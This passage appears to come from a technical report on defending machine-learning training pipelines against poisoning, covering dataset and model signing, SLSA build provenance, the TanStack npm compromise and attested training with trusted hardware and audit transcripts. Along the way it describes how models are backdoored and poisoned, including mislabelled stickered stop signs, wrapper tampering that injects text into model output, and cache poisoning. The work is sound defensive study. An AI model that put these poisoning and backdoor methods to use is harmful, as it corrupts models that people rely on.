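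Dataset signing is less developed than model signing. Maruseac and colleagues list datasets among the files an OMS manifest can cover, and a talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy (2025) showed how to record models and datasets in a single manifest. However, Sigstore describes datasets as a future extension, and CoSAI says its approach can apply to them once the software is in place. In July 2026, OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) still presented datasets as part of the format's evolution. A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signed statements about training data, but it is not a standard.

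The sign company can still sign its own snapshots, because a snapshot is a set of files and the company controls both the program that signs them and the one that checks them. Public datasets are harder to sign because thousands of strangers would have to agree on a format and on whose signature to expect.

### An early proposal to prevent poisoning

The idea of signing training data is older than OMS. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane adapted a Microsoft system that authenticates news images and video. Their version, VAMP, attaches a signed manifest to every dataset, piece of training software and model.

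A VAMP manifest contains an identifier, the location of a master copy, and one or more hashes, which cover the labels as well as the data. Models usually train on small batches of examples, so VAMP can store a hash for each batch and let the training job verify the batch on every pass. Manifests also point to earlier manifests to record what an object came from, so a fine-tuned model's manifest points to its base model's. VAMP enters the manifests in a distributed ledger, which preserves the order of publication even if a signer's clock is wrong.

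Stokes and colleagues contrast VAMP with statistical detectors, which sometimes miss poisoned data and sometimes flag clean data. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors because the two methods check different things. A detector estimates whether data is poisoned, while a signature check establishes with near certainty whether data has changed since somebody signed it.

VAMP's threat model assumes that every computer's operating system, the software tools, the manifest database and the certificate authorities are secure, which excludes most ways of compromising the training environment. It also implicitly assumes that the data is trustworthy when it is signed. The dataset's creator produces the data and signs it, and the model's developer verifies that nothing has changed since. If the creator is malicious, or has honestly collected images from malicious drivers, the poisoned dataset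 will pass every check.

The paper's opening lists insiders among those who might alter training data, and its title refers to prevention. Its conclusion claims only that VAMP mitigates "one class" of data poisoning, in which a publisher can sign the data. The paper describes a working web service but no experiment in which anyone tries to poison a model protected by it, so it supports its claim only by argument.

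### The cost of checking at load time

Frequent verification can be slow. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that a conventional processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which is a small language model by current standards, with 1.6 billion parameters. If each check takes that long, engineers will be tempted to verify the model only once, at download, which leaves the stored copy unprotected.

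Sentry hashes the model or data on the graphics processor, after loading it into the processor's memory. This speeds up the check and leaves an intruder less time to make changes between verification and use.

Datasets pose an additional problem, because a training job shuffles its examples and may mix several sources in one batch. Sentry handles this with a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual examples:

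LtHash( {M₁, …, Mₖ} ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the examples, and h hashes each one into a row of numbers. Sentry adds these rows position by position and keeps only the remainder after division by q. The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so Sentry can keep a running sum for each source as the shuffled batches arrive. At the end it compares each sum with the one the source signed. To remove an image, the company subtracts its hash, but the source then has to sign the new total.

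Sentry hashed GPT2-XL up to 500 times faster than the conventional processor when both used a lattice hash. For Merkle trees, the largest speedup was 269 times, on the same model with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the speedup was 1.1 to 30 times. On small datasets read in batches of 32, authentication on the conventional processor took 41 per cent of data-processing time for images and 76 per cent for text. With Sentry, it took 13 per cent for images and 5 per cent for text. The additional data increased storage by 5 to 6.5 per cent.

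These overheads look acceptable for a weekly training run, but the experiments were small. The image dataset had 50,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the team tested at most 128 sources, while the sign company has 20,000 vehicles. The design also has two weaknesses against poisoning. Sentry has a dataset's final sum only after processing the whole dataset. By then the model may already have trained on altered images, so the company would have to discard the run if the check failed. Gan and Ghodsi also describe hashing an image's pixels and storing the label alongside, so a changed label would not affect the sum.

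Like VAMP, Sentry assumes that the data providers are secure. It verifies that the company is training on the data each provider signed, even if that data is malicious.

### A signature covers only what the manifest lists

The C2PA standard was developed to provide signed information about the origin of photographs and video, and has since been extended to training data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites VAMP and shows how to give a dataset a signed credential. A dataset in one file needs one credential. For a dataset of many files, a top-level credential lists each file's address and hash, and individual images may also have their own credentials. If the file format cannot hold a credential, the publisher stores it in a separate file alongside the data.

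The guidance recommends that the manifest include credentials for how a dataset is split into training, test and evaluation sets, because an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the split, or even with the order in which the model sees the data. For example, a manifest that listed only the images would not show that someone had moved all the stop signs with stickers on them out of the test set.

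C2PA claims too much when it says that a signature traceable to a sensor gives assurance that an input is not part of certain attacks on a deployed model, such as extracting its parameters. An attacker can point a genuine camera at a staged scene, and the resulting image will still carry a valid signature.

Signatures on models have the same problem of scope. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the output of 15 language and vision-language models without changing their parameters. They edited only the wrapper, which is the code that prepares a model's input and formats its output, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. Neither file looked suspicious alone, but together they made the wrapper insert a harmless text banner into the model's answers. A demonstration they uploaded to Hugging Face triggered no automated security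 warning.

This is not strictly poisoning, because the model learns nothing false, but a user would see the same kind of result. In tests on five recent models, the inserted text appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases without defences, and in 75 to 82 per cent when the signature covered the model but not the wrapper and configuration file. Signing probably did not cause this modest drop, since a signature on the parameters has no effect on an unsigned wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute such variation to how programs display and filter the output.

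They argue that signing the entire release, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the attack by construction. This is true if the original producer signs the release and someone else alters it later, but not if the person who wrote the malicious wrapper also signs the release and the user accepts any valid signature.

The sign company's manifest should therefore cover every file that can change what the driver sees, including the class list and any script that processes the model's output. The vehicle should also refuse any file the manifest does not list, because an intruder might otherwise add one. A snapshot's manifest needs to cover the labels, the mixture weights and the training and test split as well as the images.

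### Which routes signing closes

With a complete manifest, signing can close four of the eight poisoning routes, each under its own conditions.

| Route | Who signs what | Who checks it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. False or stolen identity | Each vehicle signs its uploads | The upload server | An attacker copies a vehicle's key |
| 3. Alteration in transit or storage | Vehicles sign images, and labellers sign each label together with the image's hash | The training job, as it reads the data | The job trusts an earlier check |
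| 5. Substituted dataset or base model | The original publisher signs it | The download script | The script accepts any valid signer |
| 7. Replaced model | The training job signs the model as soon as it finishes | Each vehicle, before loading | An intruder controls the job's login |

Protecting the signing keys matters most for route 2. If a key is stored as an ordinary file, an attacker can copy it from a scrapped vehicle as easily as a password and produce valid signatures on a laptop. The company needs to keep each key in a chip that signs data without releasing the key, and to cancel the key when the vehicle leaves the fleet. It also has to reject repeated uploads, since an attacker without a key could resend a genuine signed image hundreds of times to increase its influence.

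Verification has to be mandatory. If 3,000 older vehicles cannot sign and the company accepts their images anyway, it receives 150,000 unsigned images a week, and an impostor can get images accepted by posing as one of those vehicles. Rejecting all unsigned images prevents this, but the recogniser is then trained on fewer pictures from older cameras and may become worse at reading them.

The check also has to name an expected signer. For a downloaded base model, this is the publisher the company chose. Naming the signer keeps out a stranger who uploads a backdoored network under a similar name, but it does not help if the chosen publisher planted the backdoor.

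Signatures don't block the other four routes because the signature is genuine in each case, as it is on the malicious driver's photographs. The bribed labeller signs his false labels, and a training job running compromised code signs the model that the code has poisoned. The insider signs with the key the company gave him, and his signature adds at most a record of whose key was used to approve the snapshot.

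## Build provenance and the use of SLSA for training runs

A signature on a model identifies who released it but does not describe how they made it. Software has the same problem. Even if reviewers have read every line of a program's source code, an attacker can tamper with the build, the automated process that turns the code into the package users install.

Build provenance is a signed record of the inputs, process and platform that produced a package. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification from OpenSSF, defines what the record contains and grades how hard it is to falsify. For a training run, the source is the training code and the dataset snapshot, the build is the run, and the package is the model.

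### One provenance statement for the weekly run

SLSA uses the in-toto format, as OMS manifests do. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists artifacts by hash, and a predicate, which contains claims about them. SLSA defines a predicate for provenance, which the sign company's training platform could fill in as follows, again with invented hashes.

| Field | Entry for this week's run |
|---|---|
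| Subject | Recogniser release, 8d17 |
| Build type | "Weekly fleet retraining", a documented template for the run |
| External parameters | Code repository and branch; "this week's approved snapshot" |
| Resolved dependencies | Training code, 5b9e; snapshot, 3e05; base model, c417; system image with all libraries, 90ad |
| Internal parameters | Processor type, data centre |
| Builder | The company's release-training platform |
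| Metadata | Run number, start and finish times |
| By-products | Hash of the training log |

Anyone who uses the platform can set the external parameters, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires the recipient to compare them with expected values. The platform sets the internal parameters, so a recipient who trusts the platform need not check them. A name like "this week's approved snapshot" can point to different data over time, as a branch in lakeFS can, so the list of dependencies records the hash it pointed to when the run began.

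SLSA advises developers to keep settings in files beside the source code. If the company stores the mixture weights and the random seed in its code repository, the hash of the training code covers them too. An engineer who overrides a mixture weight when starting the run adds an unexpected external parameter, which the program that verifies the statement should reject.

The verifier also has to check that the statement names the right builder and that the signer is authorised to sign for that builder. The company may have a second cluster for experiments, where dozens of engineers can log in. If the verifier accepted any company signature, someone on that cluster could sign a statement naming the release platform as the builder.

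The in-toto format links the steps of a pipeline through the hashes of the artifacts they use and produce. The job that freezes the data signs a statement whose subject is snapshot 3e05. The training run lists 3e05 as a dependency and the release 8d17 as its subject, and the testing job signs a report about 8d17. A release program can follow these hashes back from the model. If an intruder swaps the snapshot between freezing and training, the run will record a hash that the freezing job never signed. The company also needs a list, which in-toto calls a layout, of the steps that must have happened and who may sign for each. Without it, an attacker could leave out the testing statement.

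### The Build Levels and the Source Track

SLSA's *Build* page sets out three levels above zero. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned, and is trivial to forge, but it helps catch mistakes, such as training from code that never reached the main repository.

Level 2 requires a hosted platform to generate and sign the provenance itself. This makes tampering after the build detectable, because an altered model no longer matches the signed hash. Level 2 may still be easy to bypass during the build. SLSA describes it partly as a deterrent to people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

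Level 3 addresses tampering during the build. The platform must prevent runs from influencing one another, even within the same project, and must keep user-defined steps from accessing the signing key. The external parameters must also be complete, meaning that nobody outside the platform can influence the run in any other way. The sign company would have to start each release run in a fresh environment and sign its provenance from a separate service. According to SLSA, most existing platforms need significant changes to meet this level.

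A SLSA build level describes the build platform, and a valid signature does not prove that the platform has reached that level. Level 2 and Level 3 platforms can produce statements with the same fields and valid signatures, so the recipient has to look up the named builder and decide whether to believe the operator's claims about it.

The Build Levels take the source code as given. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November of that year, added a Source Track for threats that arise while people write, review and manage code. Its four levels, defined in SLSA's *Source*, build on one another:

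1. The organisation keeps its code in a version control system.
2. The system preserves the full history and issues signed evidence of who changed what, and when.
3. The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, for example that every change must pass the tests.
4. Two trusted people have to agree to every change to a protected branch.

These claims apply only from when a branch joins the scheme. If someone disables a rule, even for an afternoon, the period the organisation can claim for that rule restarts with the next change made under it.

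### Where training differs from building software

The company can apply all four source levels to its training code, which may change by a few hundred lines a week, but the snapshot changes by a million images. If each of two reviewers spent five seconds on each image, the review would take about 2,800 hours, or a week's work for 70 people.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. The company could treat its upload server as such a robot. But drivers supply the content, and under the Source Track they are untrusted people, who may propose changes but not approve them. In a working draft for a later version, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists robots that can submit changes without review as a route of attack, and recommends two-person review even for their changes.

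A more realistic use of Level 4 is to review the rules that select the data. Two people can check the query that builds the snapshot, the labelling instructions, the mixture weights and a summary of what each vehicle contributed. The summary would expose a vehicle that sent 400 stop signs in a week when the average vehicle sent 50 images of any kind, but not one that sent five stickered signs among 50 ordinary images.

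Even a full review could fail. SLSA requires the system to show reviewers changes in a form they can understand, and recommends displaying images as images, which a reviewer of road signs needs. But the draft states that SLSA does not currently address reviewers who approve without looking, reviewers fooled by a harmless-looking change, or two trusted people who collude. A poisoned photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker can look harmless because only its label is wrong.

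The second difference is that training on graphics processors often cannot be repeated exactly. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) likewise describes AI pipelines as non-deterministic. In software, another party can build the same source on separate machines and compare the two packages. If the build is reproducible, a mismatch is evidence of tampering, but a mismatch between two models is much weaker evidence. Methods that allow a looser comparison of training runs belong under attested training.

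The company could still train the release again on separate machines and ship that copy. This would avoid an attack confined to the first platform, even if the two models never matched, but it would roughly double the cost of the weekly run. It would not protect against poisoned data, because both runs would learn the same backdoor from the same snapshot.

Engineers are also tempted to intervene in long training jobs, for example by logging in to restart a struggling run or lower its learning rate. At Build Level 3, this counts as outside influence that the provenance has to record. The SLSA draft gives the example of a project owner who uses a remote login to alter a build in progress. At Level 3, the recorded parameters would include the login, and the verifier would reject the result. The sign company would have to ban such logins on release runs, or accept that it cannot release a rescued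 run.

Finally, provenance identifies a dataset but does not show whether it is poisoned. The entry "snapshot, 3e05" is equally accurate whether the snapshot contains no poisoned images or 500. The record may also be incomplete, because even at Level 3 dependencies are listed only on a best-effort basis. A training script could download 500 extra images from the web during the run, and the provenance might not include them. A draft Build Level 4 would require the platform to ensure that the list is complete, for instance by fetching all inputs in advance or intercepting network traffic. The company can already cut the training job off from the network and give it read access only to the listed inputs.

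### The TanStack compromise of 11 May 2026

TanStack publishes open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. One of them receives more than 12.7 million downloads a week. TanStack's releases had signed provenance. In May 2026 an attacker used TanStack's release process to publish malicious packages, which also had valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day, describes how the attack combined three weaknesses.

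The first was in a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's build service, that measured how a proposed change would affect the size of a library. Anyone can propose a change to a public project by copying it, editing the copy (called a fork) and opening a pull request. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running jobs for a stranger's first pull request. TanStack's size check used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which skips this approval and runs the job in the main project's context. The job then fetched and ran the stranger's code.

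The attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build" at 10:49 UTC on 11 May. At 11:11 they added a malicious commit containing a script of about 30,000 lines, and the size check ran it.

The script exploited the second weakness, a shared cache. To avoid downloading the same dependencies for every job, TanStack's workflows saved them in a cache that jobs for pull requests shared with jobs for releases. Each entry's key included a hash of the lock file, which lists the exact versions of the dependencies. That file was public, so the attacker could calculate the key the release workflow would use next. The script altered the stored dependencies, and at 11:29 the size check saved 1.1 gigabytes of them under that key.

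The workflow's author had seen some of the danger and given the job read-only permissions, but GitHub's caching step saves files with a separate internal credential that those permissions do not cover. Two minutes later the attacker reverted the pull request so that it contained no changes, closed it and deleted the branch. The poisoned cache stayed in place for nearly eight hours.

At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's programs along with the real dependencies. These programs exploited the third weakness, which was that the release job could request an identity token, a short-lived credential that proves to npm and Sigstore which workflow is running. They searched the memory of the process that ran the job, copied the token and used it to publish directly to npm.

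The attacker did not need the workflow's publishing step, which never ran because the tests had failed. A second release run, started by another merge, restored the same cache. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each. *CVE-2026-45321*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the same times and counts.

The provenance attached to these packages listed the correct repository, the correct workflow and the main branch, and it was accurate because the attacker's code had run there.

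An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after publication. TanStack had no alert of its own, and acknowledged that it was lucky the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. In TanStack's view, the attacker combined techniques that others had already published and copied the memory-reading script word for word, including its attribution comment, though InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) follows the common description of the attack as sophisticated.

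Anyone who installed one of the packages ran a program that collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials and used the victims' accounts to publish infected versions of other packages. By the end of the day, at least 170 packages were affected, including client libraries from Mistral AI, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Investigators it hired found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

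### Did the attack defeat Build Level 3?

Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the security firm that detected the attack, reported that the malicious npm packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The security company Snyk described the attack as the first documented case of an npm worm producing such provenance for malicious packages. On this reading, the attacker defeated the highest Build Level that SLSA currently defines.

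SLSA's maintainers disagree. They accept that the signatures were valid but say that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent a build from inserting false entries into a cache that another build uses, accessing the platform's secrets, or altering the environment of a later build. The TanStack attack depended on all three, so a platform that met Level 3 would have stopped the cache poisoning.

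The maintainers have an interest in claiming that Level 3 would have prevented the attack, but the published requirements support the claim. Level 3 already included the isolation rule before the attack, and a platform clearly breaks that rule if a stranger's pull request can change the inputs to a release. The maintainers deduced their claim from these requirements, and nobody has tested it by replaying the attack on a Level 3 platform.

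The critics also have a point. If two security companies mistook Level 2 provenance for Level 3, ordinary users are unlikely to do better, and nothing in the provenance statement would have shown them the error. A level that only an expert can establish is of limited use to someone deciding whether to install a package.

As a remedy, Snyk advises maintainers to let npm accept releases only from a named workflow on a named branch. That would block many attacks, but not this one, because the malicious code ran inside the correct workflow on the correct branch. SLSA's maintainers concede that a check for an expected builder would have passed too, and that no policy applied to the provenance afterwards can make up for attacker-controlled code in the build. They suggest an alert for any package published by a run that ended in failure, which would have caught both runs but would miss malware that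 did not break the tests.

Level 3 would not have fixed the size check either. SLSA does not cover whether a workflow runs strangers' code with the project's privileges, and an attacker able to run code this way could have looked for other credentials to steal. GitHub lets projects reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but SLSA's maintainers point out that projects then have to trust whoever controls it.

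### Shared caches and feature stores in training

The TanStack attack did not target model training, so the claim that a similar attack could poison a model is an inference. The conditions for such an attack are common, however. Training teams cache downloaded libraries and preprocessed data, such as resized images or text converted into tokens, to avoid repeating this work for every run. Many also keep a feature store, which is a database of precomputed inputs shared by several models.

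Suppose the sign company caches its resized images under the hash of each original and lets experimental jobs write to the same cache. A contractor with access only to experiments finds 500 stop signs already mislabelled as speed limits and replaces their resized images with versions that have a yellow square. Friday's run verifies snapshot 3e05, finds every original image intact, and then trains on the cached copies. Its provenance correctly lists 3e05, but the model was trained on altered copies of 500 images in that snapshot.

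SLSA's draft recommends deriving the cache key from everything that affects the entry. For a resized image, that would be:

key = h( original image ‖ resizing code ‖ library versions ‖ settings )

This key prevents an experiment with different settings from accidentally supplying images to the release run, but the contractor can still calculate the same key and store a false image under it, as the TanStack attacker did. The draft therefore also requires either that only the platform's trusted control software may write to the cache or that each entry must have its own Level 3 provenance.

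Provenance for each entry suits a feature store better than isolation, since teams set up the store to share it. The company would treat every job that writes to the store as a build, have the platform sign the job's output, and list a fixed version of the store among the training run's dependencies. Checkpoints need the same treatment because a run that resumes from a saved state takes that state as an input. Listing the checkpoint's hash as a dependency would expose an insider who altered the checkpoint before forcing a restart.

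As a cheaper check, the company could recompute a random sample of cached images from the originals and compare the results. If 500 entries in a million are false, a sample of *n* finds at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^n

which reaches 95 per cent at roughly 6,000 images. With 250 false entries the sample has to be twice as large. This works only if resizing the same image always gives the same output, so the company would have to apply any random cropping or colour changes after the cache.

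### A gate for models and datasets

Provenance has no effect unless something blocks artifacts that lack it or fail verification. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a check that every model, dataset or software package must pass before entering a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

The gate uses two sets of claims. Training claims describe how the producer made the artifact. They cover the dataset versions and hashes, the data sampling policy, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware and the run's logs. Release claims give the information needed to use the artifact safely, including its file format, whether it contains custom code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs. The producer signs the training claims as in-toto statements tied to the artifact's hash. The release claims go into a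 bill of materials, an inventory of the artifact's components.

The gate then takes these steps:

1. It checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code when a program opens them, such as Python's pickle.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance where they exist.
3. It scans packages and model files for malicious code without running them.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from security tools that have watched the artifact run, for example of unexpected network connections.

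The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and records the reasons in machine-readable form. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its format lets code run when it is loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the supplier would have to fix. If the team then loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

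The proposal is a four-page position paper that reports no results. The planned evaluation would use three kinds of test case: a package that impersonates an internal one, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. Coverage would be the fraction of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100 per cent, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless artifacts matters just as much.

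The gate would not have quarantined the TanStack packages for insufficient evidence, because their provenance was present, valid and correct. Scanning might have caught them, since Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. A backdoor in a model's parameters is much harder to detect by scanning. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis cannot fully detect subtle backdoors and that these may need task-specific tests.

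The sign company could also use such a gate on its own weekly release to block any model whose provenance listed an unexpected repository, an unapproved snapshot or the experimental cluster. The gate would check that the snapshot was the approved one but would not examine its images.

### How far SLSA closes route 6

SLSA can close much of route 6, the compromise of training code, dependencies or environment, but each part has its own conditions.

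| Attack on the training run | Control | Condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer changes the training code | Source Level 4 | Both reviewers read the change, and no exception lets it bypass them | The reviewers collude or miss it |
| Someone trains from unofficial code or with altered settings | Build Level 2 provenance | The release program compares it with expected values | Someone changes the expected values |
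| Another job tampers with the run or its cache | Build Level 3 isolation | The platform really meets Level 3 | An input is missing from the list |
| A tampered library enters the run | Fixed versions, identified by hash, with provenance for each | The library's publisher issues provenance and the company checks it | The publisher's own build is compromised |
| A platform administrator alters the run | Draft Build Environment Track | Hardware attests what software is running | The draft may change |

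At its highest level, the Build Environment Track would run builds inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrators cannot easily alter. Attested training is also based on trusted execution environments. The conditions in the second row also apply to route 7, because a model swapped in after training does not match the hash in the provenance.

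Dependencies are the weakest part. Suppose an attacker uses the maintainers' own release process, as in the TanStack attack, to publish the image-loading library that paints yellow squares. The library will have valid provenance, and a Level 3 training platform will run it. The SLSA draft includes a Dependency Track for such cases, but does not itself prescribe malware scans or a waiting period for new versions.

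The company can impose a waiting period of its own. If it had pinned its library versions by hash and adopted new releases only after a week, it would not have installed the TanStack packages, which researchers exposed within the hour. A library that altered only a few hundred training images, without stealing credentials or breaking any tests, might go unnoticed for much longer than a week. The provenance would at least record which library version each weekly model was trained with, so the company could identify the affected models once someone discovered the tampering.

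## Attested training as evidence that a model came from the stated data

A provenance statement for a training run is only as reliable as the operator of the platform that signs it. Suppose the sign company stops training on its own machines and rents time from an outside provider. Each Monday the provider returns a model with a signed statement that release 8d17 came from snapshot 3e05. A valid signature is strong evidence that the provider made this statement, but much weaker evidence that the statement is true.

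The provider could make the statement false in several ways. It could train on half the snapshot to save computing time. One of its employees could add 500 images of stickered stop signs that are not in any snapshot, or train on 3e05 and then edit the finished parameters. The company could not detect any of this from the model file, because a model's hash does not show which data produced it.

Attested training produces evidence that a model came from the stated data. The evidence can come from hardware that signs a record of the software it ran, from an auditor who repeats parts of the training run, or from a mathematical proof of the computation.

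### Training inside protected hardware

On a server, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is often a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the server's operator never holds. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The company can compare that hash with the one it expects before sending any images.

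This signature covers the software but not the data. To tie a run to a snapshot, the software inside the TEE has to hash what it reads and put the result in a signed record. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose a design from Intel Labs that does this for a whole pipeline. Applied to the sign company, it would work as follows:

1. A program called the attestation client runs beside the training job and hashes everything that goes in or comes out. Here that means the snapshot (3e05), the base model (c417), the training code (5b9e) and the finished release (8d17).
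2. The client checks the TEE's hardware, firmware and software before the job starts, and tracks changes to the parameters and settings while it runs. At the end it signs a transformation record, which contains these observations and all the hashes, with a key generated inside the TEE.
3. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back from the model, as with linked in-toto statements.
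4. The client sends its records to a log built as a Merkle tree, which accepts new entries but no edits. The log also holds "golden values", the hashes that verifiers should expect. A pipeline that repeats can start a new tree for each cycle and include the previous tree's root in it, so nobody can rewrite an old week without changing every later root.

A verifier first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the hashes match the golden values. It then checks the evidence from the TEE and follows the chain as far back as its policy requires. If the provider's employee added 500 images to the snapshot, the training record would list a hash other than 3e05. If he edited the parameters after the run, the delivered file's hash would no longer be 8d17.

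Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and tested it by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8 per cent longer in every test, and most of the extra time was spent generating the records. The team calls these tests preliminary. It based its security analysis on the design and did not report any attempt to cheat the prototype.

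The Atlas prototype relies on TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, which protects work on the central processor. But most training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), and Spoczynski and colleagues say poor support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators is an obstacle. Atlas protects data on its way to the GPU, but the team looks to confidential GPUs, which extend the TEE to the GPU itself, for fuller coverage.

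### Confidential GPUs in 2026

Newer hardware closes part of this gap. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely available GPU with a TEE, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

The slowdown from protected training on several GPUs also seems to have fallen sharply. GPUs that share a training job constantly exchange gradients, the adjustments each has computed for the parameters, and in protected mode they must encrypt and authenticate every exchange. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that this made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL. Sending the gradients in larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold.

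A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported training runs for models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters on eight Blackwell GPUs. Protection slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent at the usual 16-bit precision, though a run with 8-bit arithmetic took 24 per cent longer. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the improvement is not all due to the hardware. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

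Larger runs are harder to protect. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to take a slower path through the central processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of eight-GPU Blackwell servers, found that even within one machine, a customer can check each GPU's attestation but not the program that configures the switches between GPUs or the tables that route traffic through them, both of which the server's operator controls. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs in its next platform, Vera Rubin, which partners were due to offer from the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The recogniser's weekly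 run would probably fit on one eight-GPU machine anyway.

Physical access is a more serious problem when the provider itself is the suspect. SecurityWeek reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. These included attestation keys, which let an attacker run AI jobs outside the protected environment while appearing to run them inside it. A dishonest provider with such a key could sign a record that lists 3e05 after training on other data. Atlas excludes physical attacks from its threat model, but a provider has physical access to its own machines. TEE evidence is therefore stronger against a remote intruder, or an administrator without physical access, than against the provider's management.

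### Checking a transcript of the run

An auditor who does not trust the provider's hardware needs a check that takes less compute than repeating the whole run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops such checks. The trainer hands over a transcript of the data in the order used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints could have come from that data.

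The most direct test is to retrain one segment, the stretch between two checkpoints. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ the one the trainer reported at its end, and V the auditor's own result. The auditor computes

error = ‖V − W₁‖ / ½( ‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. This expresses the disagreement as a fraction of how far the parameters moved during the segment. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which has to be large enough to allow for the normal variation between GPU runs.

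A cheaper test uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss measures how wrong the model is. In an honest run, the score rises most at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. The auditor can check this on 1 per cent of the data without doing any training.

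A dishonest trainer might also look for a second, innocent-looking dataset that appears to lead to the same model, for instance by arranging examples so that they push the parameters towards it. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins strings, and r is a random number the trainer picks. The seed determines the order of the examples and the model's starting parameters if it is trained from scratch. Changing one bit of one example changes the entire order, so the trainer cannot adjust the dataset afterwards to fit the checkpoints. The memorisation and seed checks together use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training run, and retraining segments adds to that.

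The team tested these methods mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They caught transcripts that joined two different runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints in the middle. They could also detect a trainer who skipped part of the declared data, such as a provider that cut the run short to save money.

Undeclared additions were harder to find. The team added either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent computer code to a single segment. The memorisation test missed both, because an auditor cannot test for examples it does not know about. But the parameters moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy.

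The smaller of these additions was about 25 million tokens, nearly sixty times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Choi and colleagues state that their method does not address small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the parameters.

Suppose the sign company's provider saves 20 checkpoints in one pass through the snapshot, one for every 50,000 images. If an employee hides 500 extra images in one segment and the auditor retrains three segments at random, the auditor has a 15 per cent chance of including the altered one. If the employee spreads the images evenly, each segment contains 25 of them, or 0.05 per cent, and their effect could easily fall within the tolerance.

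The seed rule works for weekly retraining because each snapshot is a large fixed dataset. It does not work for online learning, where the data is not known in advance. The memorisation test is less certain to transfer. Choi and colleagues tested it only on language models, and they expect that image models may need a modified version because they are often trained on the same data many times. The auditor also needs the data, the code and suitable hardware. The sign company already has its data, but an outside regulator would have to receive drivers' photographs.

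### Proving the computation itself

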